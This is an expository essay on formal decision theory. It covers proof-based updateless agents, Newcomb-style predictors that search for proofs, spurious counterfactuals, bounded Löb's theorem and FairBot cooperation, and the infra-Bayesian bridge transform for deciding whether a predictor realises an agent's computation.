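These differences can cost an agent money. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a proof-based version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which FDT grew out of. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff and each choice, it looks for a PA proof of "if this agent makes this choice, it gets this payoff", and it makes the choice named in the first proof it finds. Their version searches proofs of every length, which no real program can do. Limiting the search to proofs of at most N symbols, for some large N, makes it an ordinary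 program that halts.

When this agent faces the predictor that fills the box if PA proves one-boxing, it first looks for a proof that some choice pays $1,001,000. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, because the agent would act on it and the choice would then have to pay that much. One-boxing never pays $1,001,000, and two-boxing pays it only if the box is full, which would mean PA had falsely proved that a two-boxing agent one-boxes. The agent next looks for a proof that some choice pays $1,000,000 and finds the one for one-boxing, which is short because N appears in it only as a written number. The agent therefore one-boxes, and the box is full.

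The same agent gets $1,000 from the predictor that fills the box unless PA proves two-boxing. The agent would one-box only after finding a PA proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Such a proof would show that a one-boxing agent's box is full, which implies that some sentence has no proof in PA and therefore that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the agent finds no such proof. It then looks for a proof that an action pays $1,000, finds one for two-boxing, and takes both boxes. If it had searched for proofs in PA+1, it would have received the $1,000,000.

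The forum post *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a simpler case of the same kind. Choice 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while choice 2 always pays 5. The agent takes choice 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10. PA can't prove that, so the agent takes choice 2 and gets 5. PA even proves "if the agent takes choice 1, it gets 0", since the agent would take choice 1 only if PA had proved its own consistency, and a system that does so is inconsistent. The post argues that this provable conditional doesn't describe what would really happen if the agent took choice 1. That seems right, since nearly everyone who uses PA believes that it is consistent and that choice 1 would pay 10.

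### Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle

Vladimir Slepnev removed the limit on the search in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which he credits jointly to Vladimir Nesov. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. The agent uses it only to ask whether a formal system, such as PA, proves a given sentence. It then follows three steps:

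1. If PA proves that the agent won't make some choice, make that choice immediately.
2. For each choice, find a payoff such that PA proves "if the agent makes this choice, it gets this payoff". If some choice has none, give up.
3. Make the choice with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Slepnev calls step 1 playing chicken with the universe. He tests the agent on a world program for Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor.

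The proof that the agent one-boxes has two lemmas. The first is that PA proves, from the world program alone, that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The second is that PA proves no other payoff for either choice. If PA also proved "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $42", it would prove that the agent doesn't one-box, because the agent can't get both amounts. Step 1 would then make the agent one-box, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes.

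PA can't prove the second lemma. If it could, the rest of the argument would give a PA proof that the agent one-boxes, and therefore that it doesn't two-box. Step 1 would then make the agent two-box. So the agent one-boxes, but PA can't prove that it does.

That could never happen with an ordinary halting program, which always has a trace proof of its output. The oracle agent one-boxes partly because certain proofs do not exist, which no finite record of steps can establish. Slepnev first wrote that defying a proof would make the formal system inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. With an ordinary program, "inconsistent" would have been right, because a trace proof of the actual choice would contradict the false theorem.

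For the same reason, the derivation of "if A one-boxes, the box is full" doesn't carry over to oracle agents. It relied on PA being able to turn a run of A into a proof. Slepnev's agent does perfectly against a predictor that simulates it, but not against one that fills the box only if it finds a PA proof of one-boxing. If PA is sound, step 1 ensures that PA never proves either choice, so the box stays empty whatever the agent does. The agent also doesn't reach a decision, because PA doesn't prove a single payoff for two-boxing, so step 2 fails.

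### Proofs that make themselves true

Step 1 looks perverse, but without it an agent can talk itself into a bad choice using only valid proofs. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the standard example, known as the 5-and-10 problem. An agent may take $5 or $10. It has an oracle but no step 1, and for each option it tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and stops at the first one PA proves. Suppose it tests $5 first for the $5 option, and $0 first for the $10 option. PA can then reason as follows:

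1. Suppose □(the agent takes $5). Then □(the agent doesn't take $10).
2. A false "if" part makes any conditional true, so □(if the agent takes $10, it gets $0).
3. The agent tests that payoff first and so credits the $10 option with $0. It credits the other option with $5, and takes the $5.
4. So if □(the agent takes $5), the agent takes $5.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes $5.

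The agent takes $5 without relying on any false statement. The conditional "If the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is true in formal logic because the agent doesn't take $10. Decision theorists call such a conditional a *spurious counterfactual*. The agent in effect predicts its own action by proof, and the prediction is correct because the agent acts on it.

The argument works only if the agent knows the order of its own search. Benson-Tilsen proved that the choice of an agent of this type depends only on each option's actual payoff and the payoff the agent tests first for that option. The agent is guaranteed to make the best choice, whatever the actual payoffs, if and only if it tests the highest possible payoff first for every option. Testing in this order has the same effect as step 1. If PA refuted some choice, the agent would credit that choice with the maximum payoff and take a choice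 credited in this way, and PA would be unsound. The agent in Soares and Fallenstein also tests payoffs from highest to lowest, so it has this protection without a separate step.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that the protection applies only when an agent reasons about itself. Consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High pays 3, Medium pays 2 and Low pays 1. PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves "if the program outputs 'Medium', it gets 3". The procedure may therefore recommend Medium as the program's best option.

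Benson-Tilsen is also dissatisfied with playing chicken. The agent deliberately undermines its self-knowledge, and nobody had shown that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the step. The step is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may give the action only an infinitesimal probability.

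In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev showed that the problem can come from outside the agent. His agent checks a proof supplied by another program, Q, and if the proof is valid and shows that some choice is best, the agent makes that choice. Choice 1 pays $5 and the alternative pays $10. Q searches for a proof of the sentence X, "if the agent makes choice 1 it gets $5, and if it doesn't it gets at most $5". If X is provable, Q finds a proof, the agent accepts it and makes choice 1, and both halves of X are true. So PA proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore gives the agent a valid proof, and the agent takes $5 instead of $10. Checking that proofs are valid is not enough to protect an agent from whoever selects them.

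Slepnev adds that this can happen without malice. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The genuine proof that the alternative is better must account for the calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out and so may be much shorter. A search that starts with the choices that have the shortest proofs could then go wrong. Readers of the 2011 post had suggested dismissing a conditional as silly if the quickest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such rule by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

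### What changes when proofs have a length limit

Any predictor that finishes has to limit its proof search. Here □ₖS means "S has a proof in PA of at most k symbols", and the predictor fills the box if and only if □_L(A one-boxes), for some limit L. This limit changes both conditionals about the payoff.

The conditional "If A one-boxes, the box is full" may now be false. Whenever A one-boxes, a trace of its run proves that it does, but that proof may be longer than L, so the predictor may not find it and may leave the box empty. The conditional is guaranteed to hold if L is large enough to cover a trace of A's whole run, but then the predictor could have run A instead.

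PA no longer needs an extra axiom to prove "If A two-boxes, the box is empty", because there are finitely many strings of L symbols and PA can check that none is a proof that A one-boxes. But Duclaux and colleagues stress that proving that a search failed can take more symbols than the search allows. One example is an agent that looks for a proof of its own choice and does the opposite. A short proof that its search fails would give a short proof of its choice, which the agent would find and then act against.

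The minimum length of such confirmations is an open problem. For each n, PA proves "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this proof needs at least nᵋ symbols for some ε above zero, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. Some results in the program tournament of Duclaux and colleagues depended on this question. The unlimited PrudentBot could use PA+1 to prove that a search in PA fails, whereas a program with a length limit can only be given a higher limit.

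The limit on proof length can also determine the outcome of a simple game. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent defects. With k = 10, it cooperates with DefectBot, which always defects, because no proof of this fits in ten characters. It finds a proof and defects when k = 1,000,000,000, or roughly 200,000 pages.

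### Löb's theorem for limited proofs

Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two FairBots with limited proof searches cooperate if the limit is high enough. This wasn't obvious, because the cooperation of FairBots with unlimited searches depends on Löb's theorem, which concerns proofs of any length.

The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Let f(k) be a computable length limit that grows fast enough with k. If PA proves that for every k, □_f(k) p(k) implies p(k), then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

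How fast the limit f(k) must grow depends on two lengths. Writing the number k takes about log k symbols. Proving that a proof of length n exists takes more than n symbols, up to some bound E(n), which Critch expects to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system. So f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. If E(n) is roughly proportional to n, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k, and f(k) = k easily does.

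The proof follows that of Löb's theorem while keeping count of symbols. It uses a smaller limit g(k) that also outgrows log k and for which E(g(k)) is well below f(k). A standard construction gives a statement ψ(k) that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
2. Then there is a slightly longer proof of what ψ(k) is equivalent to, namely "if ψ(k) has such a proof, then p(k)".
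3. There is also a proof, of at most E(g(k)) symbols, that ψ(k) has such a proof.
4. Joining these gives a proof of p(k). For large k it fits within f(k) symbols, so p(k) is true by the theorem's assumption.
5. Steps 1 to 4 establish "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", which is ψ(k).
6. The argument so far is a single proof of fixed length covering all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, which for large k fits within g(k).
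7. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

For FairBots, let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so the assumption of the theorem holds. The two programs therefore cooperate when k is above some threshold, whose value the theorem doesn't give. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. Most expected each search to depend on the other's result, so that both would reach their limits without finding a proof.

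The result also holds for different programs with different search limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and its search limit must grow with the length of the opponent's code, because the proofs must mention that code. Critch's argument depends on assumptions about how efficiently the formal system handles proofs. Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption about proof checking with a weaker bound, which they proved for a particular system based on PA, and they checked the theorem in Lean.

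### When the agent can out-compute the predictor

The FairBots can treat each other alike because neither needs to follow the other's search to the end. Newcomb's problem becomes much stranger when the agent can follow the predictor's search to the end. Gary Drescher proposed this case, known as *agent simulates predictor*, and Slepnev published it in 2011.

The predictor looks for a PA proof of at most L symbols that the agent one-boxes, and fills the box if it finds one. The agent, which has far more computing power, runs the predictor's entire search and learns whether the box is full. It then treats the box's contents as fixed and two-boxes in either case to get the extra $1,000.

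This can be seen from the agent's code without running the search, and the proof by cases is short. The predictor therefore finds no proof of one-boxing (assuming PA is consistent) and leaves the box empty. The agent correctly calculates that the box is empty and leaves with $1,000. A program that only prints "one box" gets $1,000,000.

The agent in Soares and Fallenstein fails in the same way, even though nobody programmed it to treat the prediction as settled. Suppose its limit N is large enough for a proof that traces the predictor's whole search. If the box were full, the agent would prove that it is full and that two-boxing therefore pays $1,001,000. It looks for that payoff first, so it would two-box. But the box is full only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, so if PA is sound, the box is empty. The agent proves that the box is empty, finds that two-boxing pays $1,000, and takes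 both boxes.

Yet the same agent one-boxed when the predictor's search for a proof of one-boxing had no limit. The box was full then too, but any proof of that had to include a proof of the agent's own choice, and every such proof was longer than N. The agent therefore couldn't find out what was in the box before it chose, but it could prove that the box would be full if it one-boxed. Stronger axioms wouldn't help the predictor with the short limit, because an agent able to trace the predictor's search would still learn the result and two-box.

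Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which greater predictive power backfires in a similar way. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent but knows it is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best reply to 9. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first mover's advantage.

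### Has the dependence failed?

Drescher's case can be taken to show that the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's choice at all. The predictor responds to whether a short proof exists, and an output can lack a short proof. Suppose an agent one-boxes only because of the result of a huge calculation with no shortcut. The predictor leaves the box empty, so the agent gets nothing. Replacing the agent with a program that prints "one box" would keep the output the same but fill the box. A predictor with a short limit thus treats equivalent programs differently, which the unlimited prover never does with programs that halt. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev classed agent simulates predictor among the "slightly 'unfair'" problems, for which he had no good explanation. The agent also has a defence, because PA proves that the box is empty and therefore proves "if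 the agent one-boxes, it gets nothing".

On the opposite view, the prediction still depends on the agent just as much, but the agent makes poor use of this dependence. The theorem it cites is weak support for two-boxing, since the 5-and-10 problem shows that a true conditional can be a bad guide to action. The box is empty because the agent two-boxes whatever it learns. If the agent were edited to run the predictor's search as before but then one-box whatever the result, the proof by two cases would be just as short and would conclude that the agent one-boxes, so the predictor would fill the box.

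The agent can also use what it learns. Suppose it runs the predictor's search, then one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty. If PA proves within L symbols that this agent one-boxes, the box is full, the agent finds that out, and it one-boxes. PA can prove this conditional for every L, so by Critch's theorem, for every L above some threshold, PA proves within L symbols that the agent one-boxes. The box is then full, and the agent gets $1,000,000. This agent is a FairBot with the predictor as its opponent. It knows what the box contains before it chooses, so knowing the prediction doesn't explain why Drescher's agent loses the money.

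A causal decision theorist will object that this agent sees a full box and still passes up $1,000. Critch discusses a similar objection about two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms. The first proves that the second will cooperate before the second has printed anything, so the second would seem to lose nothing by printing "defect". Critch replies that no program can gain this way, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Likewise, if PA is sound, no agent can take both boxes from this predictor and find the opaque one full.

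The second view fits Drescher's agent better. Its choice has a short proof, editing the agent so that it provably one-boxes changes the prediction, and it loses the million because of the rule it follows after learning the prediction. The first view is right about agents whose choice has no proof of L symbols or fewer. The box is empty for them whichever choice they make, and an edit that flips their output leaves it empty unless the edit also gives one-boxing a proof that short.

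An agent that can edit its own code could avoid Drescher's trap by adopting a simpler rule before the predictor reads that code. How an agent should reason if the predictor already has its code is harder to say. UDT was meant to help with this kind of problem, since it chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, without first taking its actual observations into account. But in the version that Soares and Fallenstein formalise, the agent evaluates policies by searching for proofs, and the results it proves along the way don't count as observations, so the policy doesn't cover them. To escape the trap in general, the agent would have to choose how to respond to the results of its own calculations before doing them.

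## A formal test: does the physical world fix the computation's result?

In FDT, whoever draws the graph decides whether a prediction depends on the agent's output. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) replaces part of that decision with a calculation. The calculation starts from a belief about how programs' outputs and the physical world are related. A formula called the *bridge transform* then gives the probability that the world *realises* a program, meaning that the physical state fixes the program's output.

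Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel wanted this test for an agent that has a description of the whole universe and must find itself in it. In episode 14 of AXRP, Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent whose program takes "red room" as input and returns "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand". If a hypothesis implies that the physical world would differ depending on which one the program returns, then according to that hypothesis the universe is running the program on that input. Filan asked about cases where another party has the agent's source code and only reasons about it. Kosoy saw a connection, but thought that infra-Bayesianism, the theory of uncertainty behind the test, could handle predictors without the physicalist part. The test still gives definite answers about such predictors.

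### The joint belief and the bridge transform

A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program under consideration. If the agent is the only program, there are two computational universes, one in which it returns "one box" and one in which it returns "two boxes". Only one can be correct, but a reasoner who hasn't worked out the output can treat both as possible. A *physical state* is a way the physical world could be. For now it consists only of the contents of the opaque box. It has to leave out the agent's hardware, because the test is whether anything in the physical state fixes the output, and the agent's own run always would.

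A *joint belief* is a set of probability distributions over combinations of computational universes and physical states. Using a set instead of a single distribution allows for *Knightian uncertainty*, where the reasoner has no probability to assign. Suppose a reasoner has no idea what the agent will do but knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. The belief then contains a distribution for every probability of one-boxing from 0 to 1. In all of them, the box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes.

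An infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its worst expected result across a set of probability distributions. To evaluate one-boxing, it keeps only the distributions in which its program certainly returns "one box", and it evaluates two-boxing in the same way. The expected payoffs are the same as FDT's, so the agent one-boxes. It needs no separate theory of counterpossibles, because its belief still allows for the output it won't give.

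Let Γ be the set of computational universes, Φ the set of physical states and Θ the joint belief, whose distributions are over pairs (y, x) with y from Γ and x from Φ. The bridge transform adds a third item, α, which is the set of computational universes that the physical state leaves open. A distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transform of Θ if and only if it meets two conditions:

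1. In every triple with positive probability, y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, discard the triples in which s(y) is not a member of α, and then delete α from the rest. The result belongs to Θ.

(The formal version allows probabilities that add up to less than 1, so discarding triples causes no trouble.)

The first condition is that the physical state never rules out the actual outputs. The second is that the outputs can vary freely within α, with the physical world held fixed, without producing anything the belief excludes. A program is realised if all members of α give it the same output.

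If the predictor is always right, the belief allows only "one box" with a full box and "two boxes" with an empty one. If a full box left both outputs open, the second condition would permit switching the output to "two boxes" while the box stayed full, which the belief excludes. So a full box leaves only "one box" open, and the program is realised. If the predictor tosses a fair coin instead, switching the output never produces anything the belief excludes, so both outputs can remain open.

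### Predictors of different accuracy

For a predictor that is right 99% of the time about either choice, the answer lies between these two. Let u be the probability that the box is full and both outputs are open. If we switch the output to "two boxes" in all these cases, the result must be consistent with the belief, under which the box is full at most 1% of the time when the agent two-boxes. So u is at most 0.01. By the same argument with the choices reversed, the probability that the box is empty and both outputs are open is also at most 0.01. The program is therefore unrealised with probability at most 0.02.

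Kosoy and Appel proved the general rule for a program with two possible outputs, each with a probability distribution over physical states. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which here is (|0.99 − 0.01| + |0.01 − 0.99|)/2 = 0.98. The greatest probability that the program is unrealised is 1 minus this distance.

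| Predictor | Chance of a full box if the agent one-boxes | Chance of a full box if it two-boxes | Distance | Greatest probability that the program is unrealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Right 99% of the time | 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Right 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
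| Always expects one-boxing | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The 0.02 can be read as how often the predictor ignores the agent's output. A predictor that is right 99% of the time fills the box exactly as often as one that knows the output 98% of the time and tosses a fair coin the other 2%, since the coin is right half the time. Kosoy and Appel proved that 2% is the largest share that any such description can give to the part that ignores the output.

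The last two rows of the table show that the test measures something slightly different from accuracy. A predictor that is always wrong realises the program, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can infer the output from the box. A predictor that always predicts one-boxing would be right 99% of the time in a population where 99% of agents one-box, but its box contains no information about any of them.

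The calculation uses only the chance of a full box given each output. Running the agent, writing a trace proof and finding a shortcut proof therefore all get the same score if they give the same chances. A simulator whose hardware fails 1% of the time and a prover whose assistant misreads the result 1% of the time both score 0.02. A limit on the prover's search matters only if it changes those chances. If the search is too short to find a proof of either choice, the box is empty whatever the agent outputs, so the distance is 0 and the box's contents do not fix the output.

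### What the predictor's memory fixes

Describing more of the physical world than the box can reveal more about the agent's choice. Suppose a predictor always works out the choice and then tosses a coin, filling the box correctly on heads and incorrectly on tails. The box alone matches the choice half the time, so the distance is 0. The box and the coin together determine the choice, so the distance is 1.

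Now suppose the physical state includes everything in the predictor's memory, and the computational universes include the agent's intermediate results. Suppose also that the agent from earlier, which forces its estimate of the predictor's accuracy into a range where it always one-boxes, has an original estimate of 73%. A simulator calculates and stores this number, so its memory would be different if the number were different. Its physical state therefore fixes both the estimate and the choice. A trace proof also fixes both, because it contains the estimate.

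The shortcut proof relies only on the final comparison and the line that forces the estimate into range. The prover's notes would be the same whether the original estimate was 12% or 95%, so they don't determine it. Describing the notes in more detail, down to the ink, wouldn't help, because the ink doesn't depend on the estimate either. The prover therefore realises the agent's choice but not the calculation that the agent spent hours on.

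Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, illustrates the standard with 7 × 9. For this computation to be unrealised, nothing physical could depend on the answer. Nobody could have typed it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. The grid counts even if the person who laid it out never multiplied anything, because the test is whether the answer makes a physical difference.

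Ogren's other example is being kissed by a tall, strong man in a thunderstorm. Fixing exactly how a given person's brain would respond means realising that person's experience. But a straight man who dislikes getting wet can conclude, without realising anything so detailed, that he wouldn't enjoy it. His conclusion rules out some possible responses and leaves many open. A shortcut proof about an agent also leaves many responses open, but it rules out every response with the wrong final choice.

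Some shortcut proofs, however, do fix the intermediate results. The proof about the odd-number agent uses the theorem that the total after k additions is k². If the predictor writes down only true theorems, its notes are compatible with just one value for each of the million totals. The test therefore counts all the totals as realised, although the predictor never did the additions. (Writing down the axioms of PA wouldn't have this effect, because the predictor would write the same axioms whatever the totals were.) The proof that counts the odd numbers between 1 and 10^12 is an intermediate case, because it needs to fix only whether the final total is odd or even.

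### Running a program or having information about it

Soto (2022) makes a similar criticism in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*. (PreDCA is Kosoy's proposal for aligning AI systems, and it relies on the bridge transform to find out which programs the world is running.) Soto considers two programs that examine the same formal system. One searches for a contradiction, and the other searches for a model, which would show that there is no contradiction. If either succeeds, the other can't. Suppose the universe runs only the first program. Supposing a different result for the second would still change the first program's result, and therefore the physical world. The test therefore counts the second program as realised, although nothing runs it. Soto concludes that the bridge transform detects which results the universe has information about, rather than which programs it runs.

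In the discussion that followed, Soto gave a more vivid version of the example, in which a simulated room contains a human and a computer that searches for a contradiction. If the computer finds one, the human gets an electric shock and screams, and the program outputs whether the human screamed. Soto asked whether a program that settles the same question by only searching for a model contains a suffering human. Kosoy replied that the room realises many other computations, namely everything the human does along the way. The search for a model realises only the one bit about the scream, and nobody can extract the rest by rearranging its output.

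Kosoy's reply distinguishes the simulated room from the search, and the simulator from the prover that skips the agent's estimate. But Kosoy concedes Soto's main point. The two programs differ because the world contains more information about one of them, and the odd-number proof shows that a few lines of algebra can supply information about every step. This is an advantage, though Soto treats it as a defect to repair, when testing whether a prediction depends on the agent's output, because the test can then detect a dependence that doesn't involve running the agent.

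### Predictors that prove only the last step

Kosoy and Appel treat an agent that acts more than once as a program that takes a history of its past actions and observations and returns its next action. When the agent compares policies, it takes responsibility for what it does after a given history only if the physical world realises all its earlier actions in that history and those actions match what the history records. Any computer the agent has consulted must also have given correct answers.

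This condition is meant to let the agent learn. Someone could run its program with false memories, and an agent that took responsibility for its behaviour in such runs could never rely on its memory. Kosoy told Filan that the agent treats a simulation that begins with unexplained memories as something external that it doesn't control.

The condition makes no difference in the standard Newcomb's problem, where the agent acts only once. Suppose instead that the agent first accepts or refuses an invitation and, if it accepts, chooses between one box and two. Nobody ever switches the agent on, but a predictor with its source code gives $1,000,000 to the agent's favourite charity if it expects the agent to one-box after accepting. If the predictor simulates the agent from the beginning, the simulation carries out the acceptance and then the choice, so an agent that cares about the charity has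 a reason to adopt a one-boxing policy. But if the predictor proves only that the agent one-boxes after accepting, the proof leaves open whether the agent would accept. The agent then treats the prediction as outside its control, and a one-boxing policy gains nothing in the worst case.

The condition doesn't necessarily favour simulation, since a simulator that starts the program halfway, with a memory of having accepted, also fails it. A prover can meet it by also proving that the agent accepts, without reproducing the reasoning behind the acceptance. If someone runs the agent and it accepts, that run meets the condition, even for a predictor that proved only the last step, because a physical state can describe the whole history of the world.

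Kosoy and Appel call this part of their theory tentative. They had one result supporting it, which is that the condition never holds an agent responsible for what its policy would do in situations that the policy rules out.

### Does the belief already contain the answer?

The test takes the joint belief as given, but that belief already includes how the box's contents vary with the agent's output, which seems to be the point in dispute. A reasoner who believes that the box is full 80% of the time if the program returns "one box" and 20% of the time otherwise will get 0.4, even if the predictor looked only at the programmer's passport.

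If the prover's search also counts as a program with its own output, there are four computational universes, because the agent and the search can each give either answer. The box is full exactly when the search finds a proof of one-boxing. If the belief treats the two outputs as unrelated, a full box fixes the search's output but not the agent's, so the agent is unrealised. If the belief includes the fact that the search always agrees with the agent, only two universes remain, and a full box fixes both outputs. Kosoy and Appel proved that when a belief makes one program's output a function of other programs' outputs, one can leave that program out of the calculation and work out its result afterwards.

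If the predictor simulates the agent, the reasoner needs no extra premise, because the predictor runs the agent's own program, which has only one output in each computational universe. The method of prediction doesn't appear in the calculation, but it can affect what the reasoner has to know beforehand. Löb's theorem creates the same difference for agents that reason strictly within PA. Soto expects any capable agent to recognise logical connections between programs, since it would otherwise lack basic mathematics. That expectation seems fair for the soundness of a proof search.

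Kosoy answers the wider objection by saying that nobody has to put the links in by hand. The agent starts with a prior that favours simple hypotheses, only some of which link programs to physical events, and its observations narrow them down. This works well against a link based on nationality, because once the agent has seen a few Scottish programs two-box, a predictor that relies on nationality will have made visible mistakes. It also supports linking the prover's prediction to the program's output. After watching the prover handle thousands of programs, the agent should find "the box is full if the program one-boxes" simpler than the same rule with an exception for itself.

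No observation can show what the prover would have done if the agent's unchanged code had returned something else. Two hypotheses that agree about every actual program can still disagree about this counterfactual, and only the preference for simplicity decides between them. Kosoy and Appel hadn't yet defined a suitable prior when they published the theory, so it isn't certain which hypothesis the theory would favor.

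### The reasoner must not know the output

The test fails when a reasoner's belief is a single ordinary probability distribution. Suppose the reasoner thinks the agent is 50% likely to one-box and knows that the predictor tosses a fair coin, so each combination of choice and box has a probability of 25%. If the transform gave any probability to cases in which the agent one-boxes and both outputs are open, the second condition would permit switching those cases to "two boxes". Two-boxing would then have a probability above 50%, which the belief excludes. The same argument applies to cases in which the agent two-boxes. The transform therefore counts the program as realised, although the coin has nothing to do with the program.

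Knowing the output has the same effect. If the belief contains only "one box", no other output can remain open, whatever the predictor did. Someone who has followed the proof about the odd-number agent can use the test to find out whether a given predictor realises that agent's choice only if they set aside what they know.

Kosoy and Appel intend this. They think it makes sense to ask whether the world is running a program only if one has Knightian uncertainty about the result. They also consider whether this makes realisation subjective, and argue that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the physical world, so the world contains information about that fact. A second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist must also accept that the fact is realised if the first learns it. They left a formal treatment for later work. The argument is plausible for the universe as a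 whole, but it is less useful for judging a particular predictor, because the information that settles the question may be in the reasoner's head.

### When can the test say that a program isn't realised?

All the figures in the table are upper limits. Even for a coin toss, the original transform can show only that the program *may* be unrealised, not that it is. Kosoy and Appel's reason is that a more detailed description of the world may always reveal computations that a coarser one missed. For example, the predictor might have run the agent to the end, thrown away the result and then tossed the coin, and nobody could tell from the box.

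Kosoy and Appel's agents plan for the worst case, and if an agent wants some program not to run, the worst case is always that it runs. The theory therefore allows only preferences under which realising more computations is never worse. Kosoy described this *monotonicity principle* to Filan as the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. It implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that an agent can't prefer that a program consisting of someone's suffering not run.

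Ogren's version, the *conservative* bridge transform, removes the restriction. It first applies the original transform, then keeps only the distributions that leave as much open as possible, and finally adds back what the second condition requires. Under the conservative transform, the program is unrealised for the predictor that tosses a coin. For the predictor that is right 99% of the time, the probability that the program is unrealised is exactly 0.02, whereas the original transform allows any value from 0 to 0.02.

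The drawback of Ogren's conservative transform is that learning more can add possibilities that the reasoner had excluded. Ogren gives an example with one program, two possible results and a single physical state. For a reasoner who knows nothing about the result, the transform classifies the program as unrealised, since the physical state is the same either way. If the reasoner then learns that the result is 1, the transform classifies the program as realised. The original transform avoids this reversal because it never excluded the possibility that the program is realised. Similarly, if someone judging the coin-tossing predictor found a proof that the agent one-boxes, the program would go from unrealised to realised, although neither the predictor nor the box had changed. The conservative transform can therefore show that a predictor doesn't realise an agent's choice only to someone who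 doesn't yet know the choice.

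## Whether the predictor contains an instance of the agent

The bridge transform counts a program's result as realised if the physical world fixes that result, even if nobody ran the program. Philosophers of mind usually ask instead what a physical system must do to carry out a computation. They disagree, and some of their answers imply that a predictor that only proves what an agent will do still contains an instance of that agent.

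A convenient test case is the agent that adds the whole numbers from 1 to N and one-boxes if the total is even. For N = 3, its run has four states, each made up of the next number to add and the total so far: (3, 0), (2, 3), (1, 5) and (0, 6).

### A pairing of states

On the least demanding account, a system carries out a computation if someone can pair its physical states with the program's states so that they come in the right order. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on this account, almost everything carries out almost every computation. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) illustrates his argument with a system that changes state every minute from 12:00 to 12:07. If the states at even minutes stand for 1 and the others for 0, the system produces 10101010. If the first four states stand for 1 and the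 last four for 0, the same physical process produces 11110000, and nothing in the system makes either labelling the correct one.

A cooling cup of tea has a different temperature at 12:00, 12:01, 12:02 and 12:03. If those temperatures are paired with the agent's four states, then on this account the tea has run the agent. For N = 10^12 the run has a trillion and one states, but temperature varies continuously, so the cooling can be divided as finely as necessary. The account implies that every predictor contains an instance of the agent, even one that bases its prediction on the programmer's nationality, so it doesn't help distinguish between predictors.

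A milder version of the problem, like the one MacAskill illustrated with a foreign calculator, is harder to avoid. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, describe an electronic gate whose output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", and "or" if 5 volts means "false". Hemmo and Shenker consider it uncontroversial that sufficiently complex systems carry out more than one computation at a time. This matters little here, because a simulator that also carries out a second computation still carries out the agent's.

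### Matching causal structure

David Chalmers and other philosophers answered Putnam by requiring the pairing to reflect what causes what. In Chalmers's version, each part of the program's state corresponds to a separate part of the system. The system must also be built so that, if it had been in a different state, it would have moved to the state the program's rule requires. The tea fails both conditions because no part of it holds the total and, if it had been warmer at 12:01, its later temperatures would not have followed the rules of addition.

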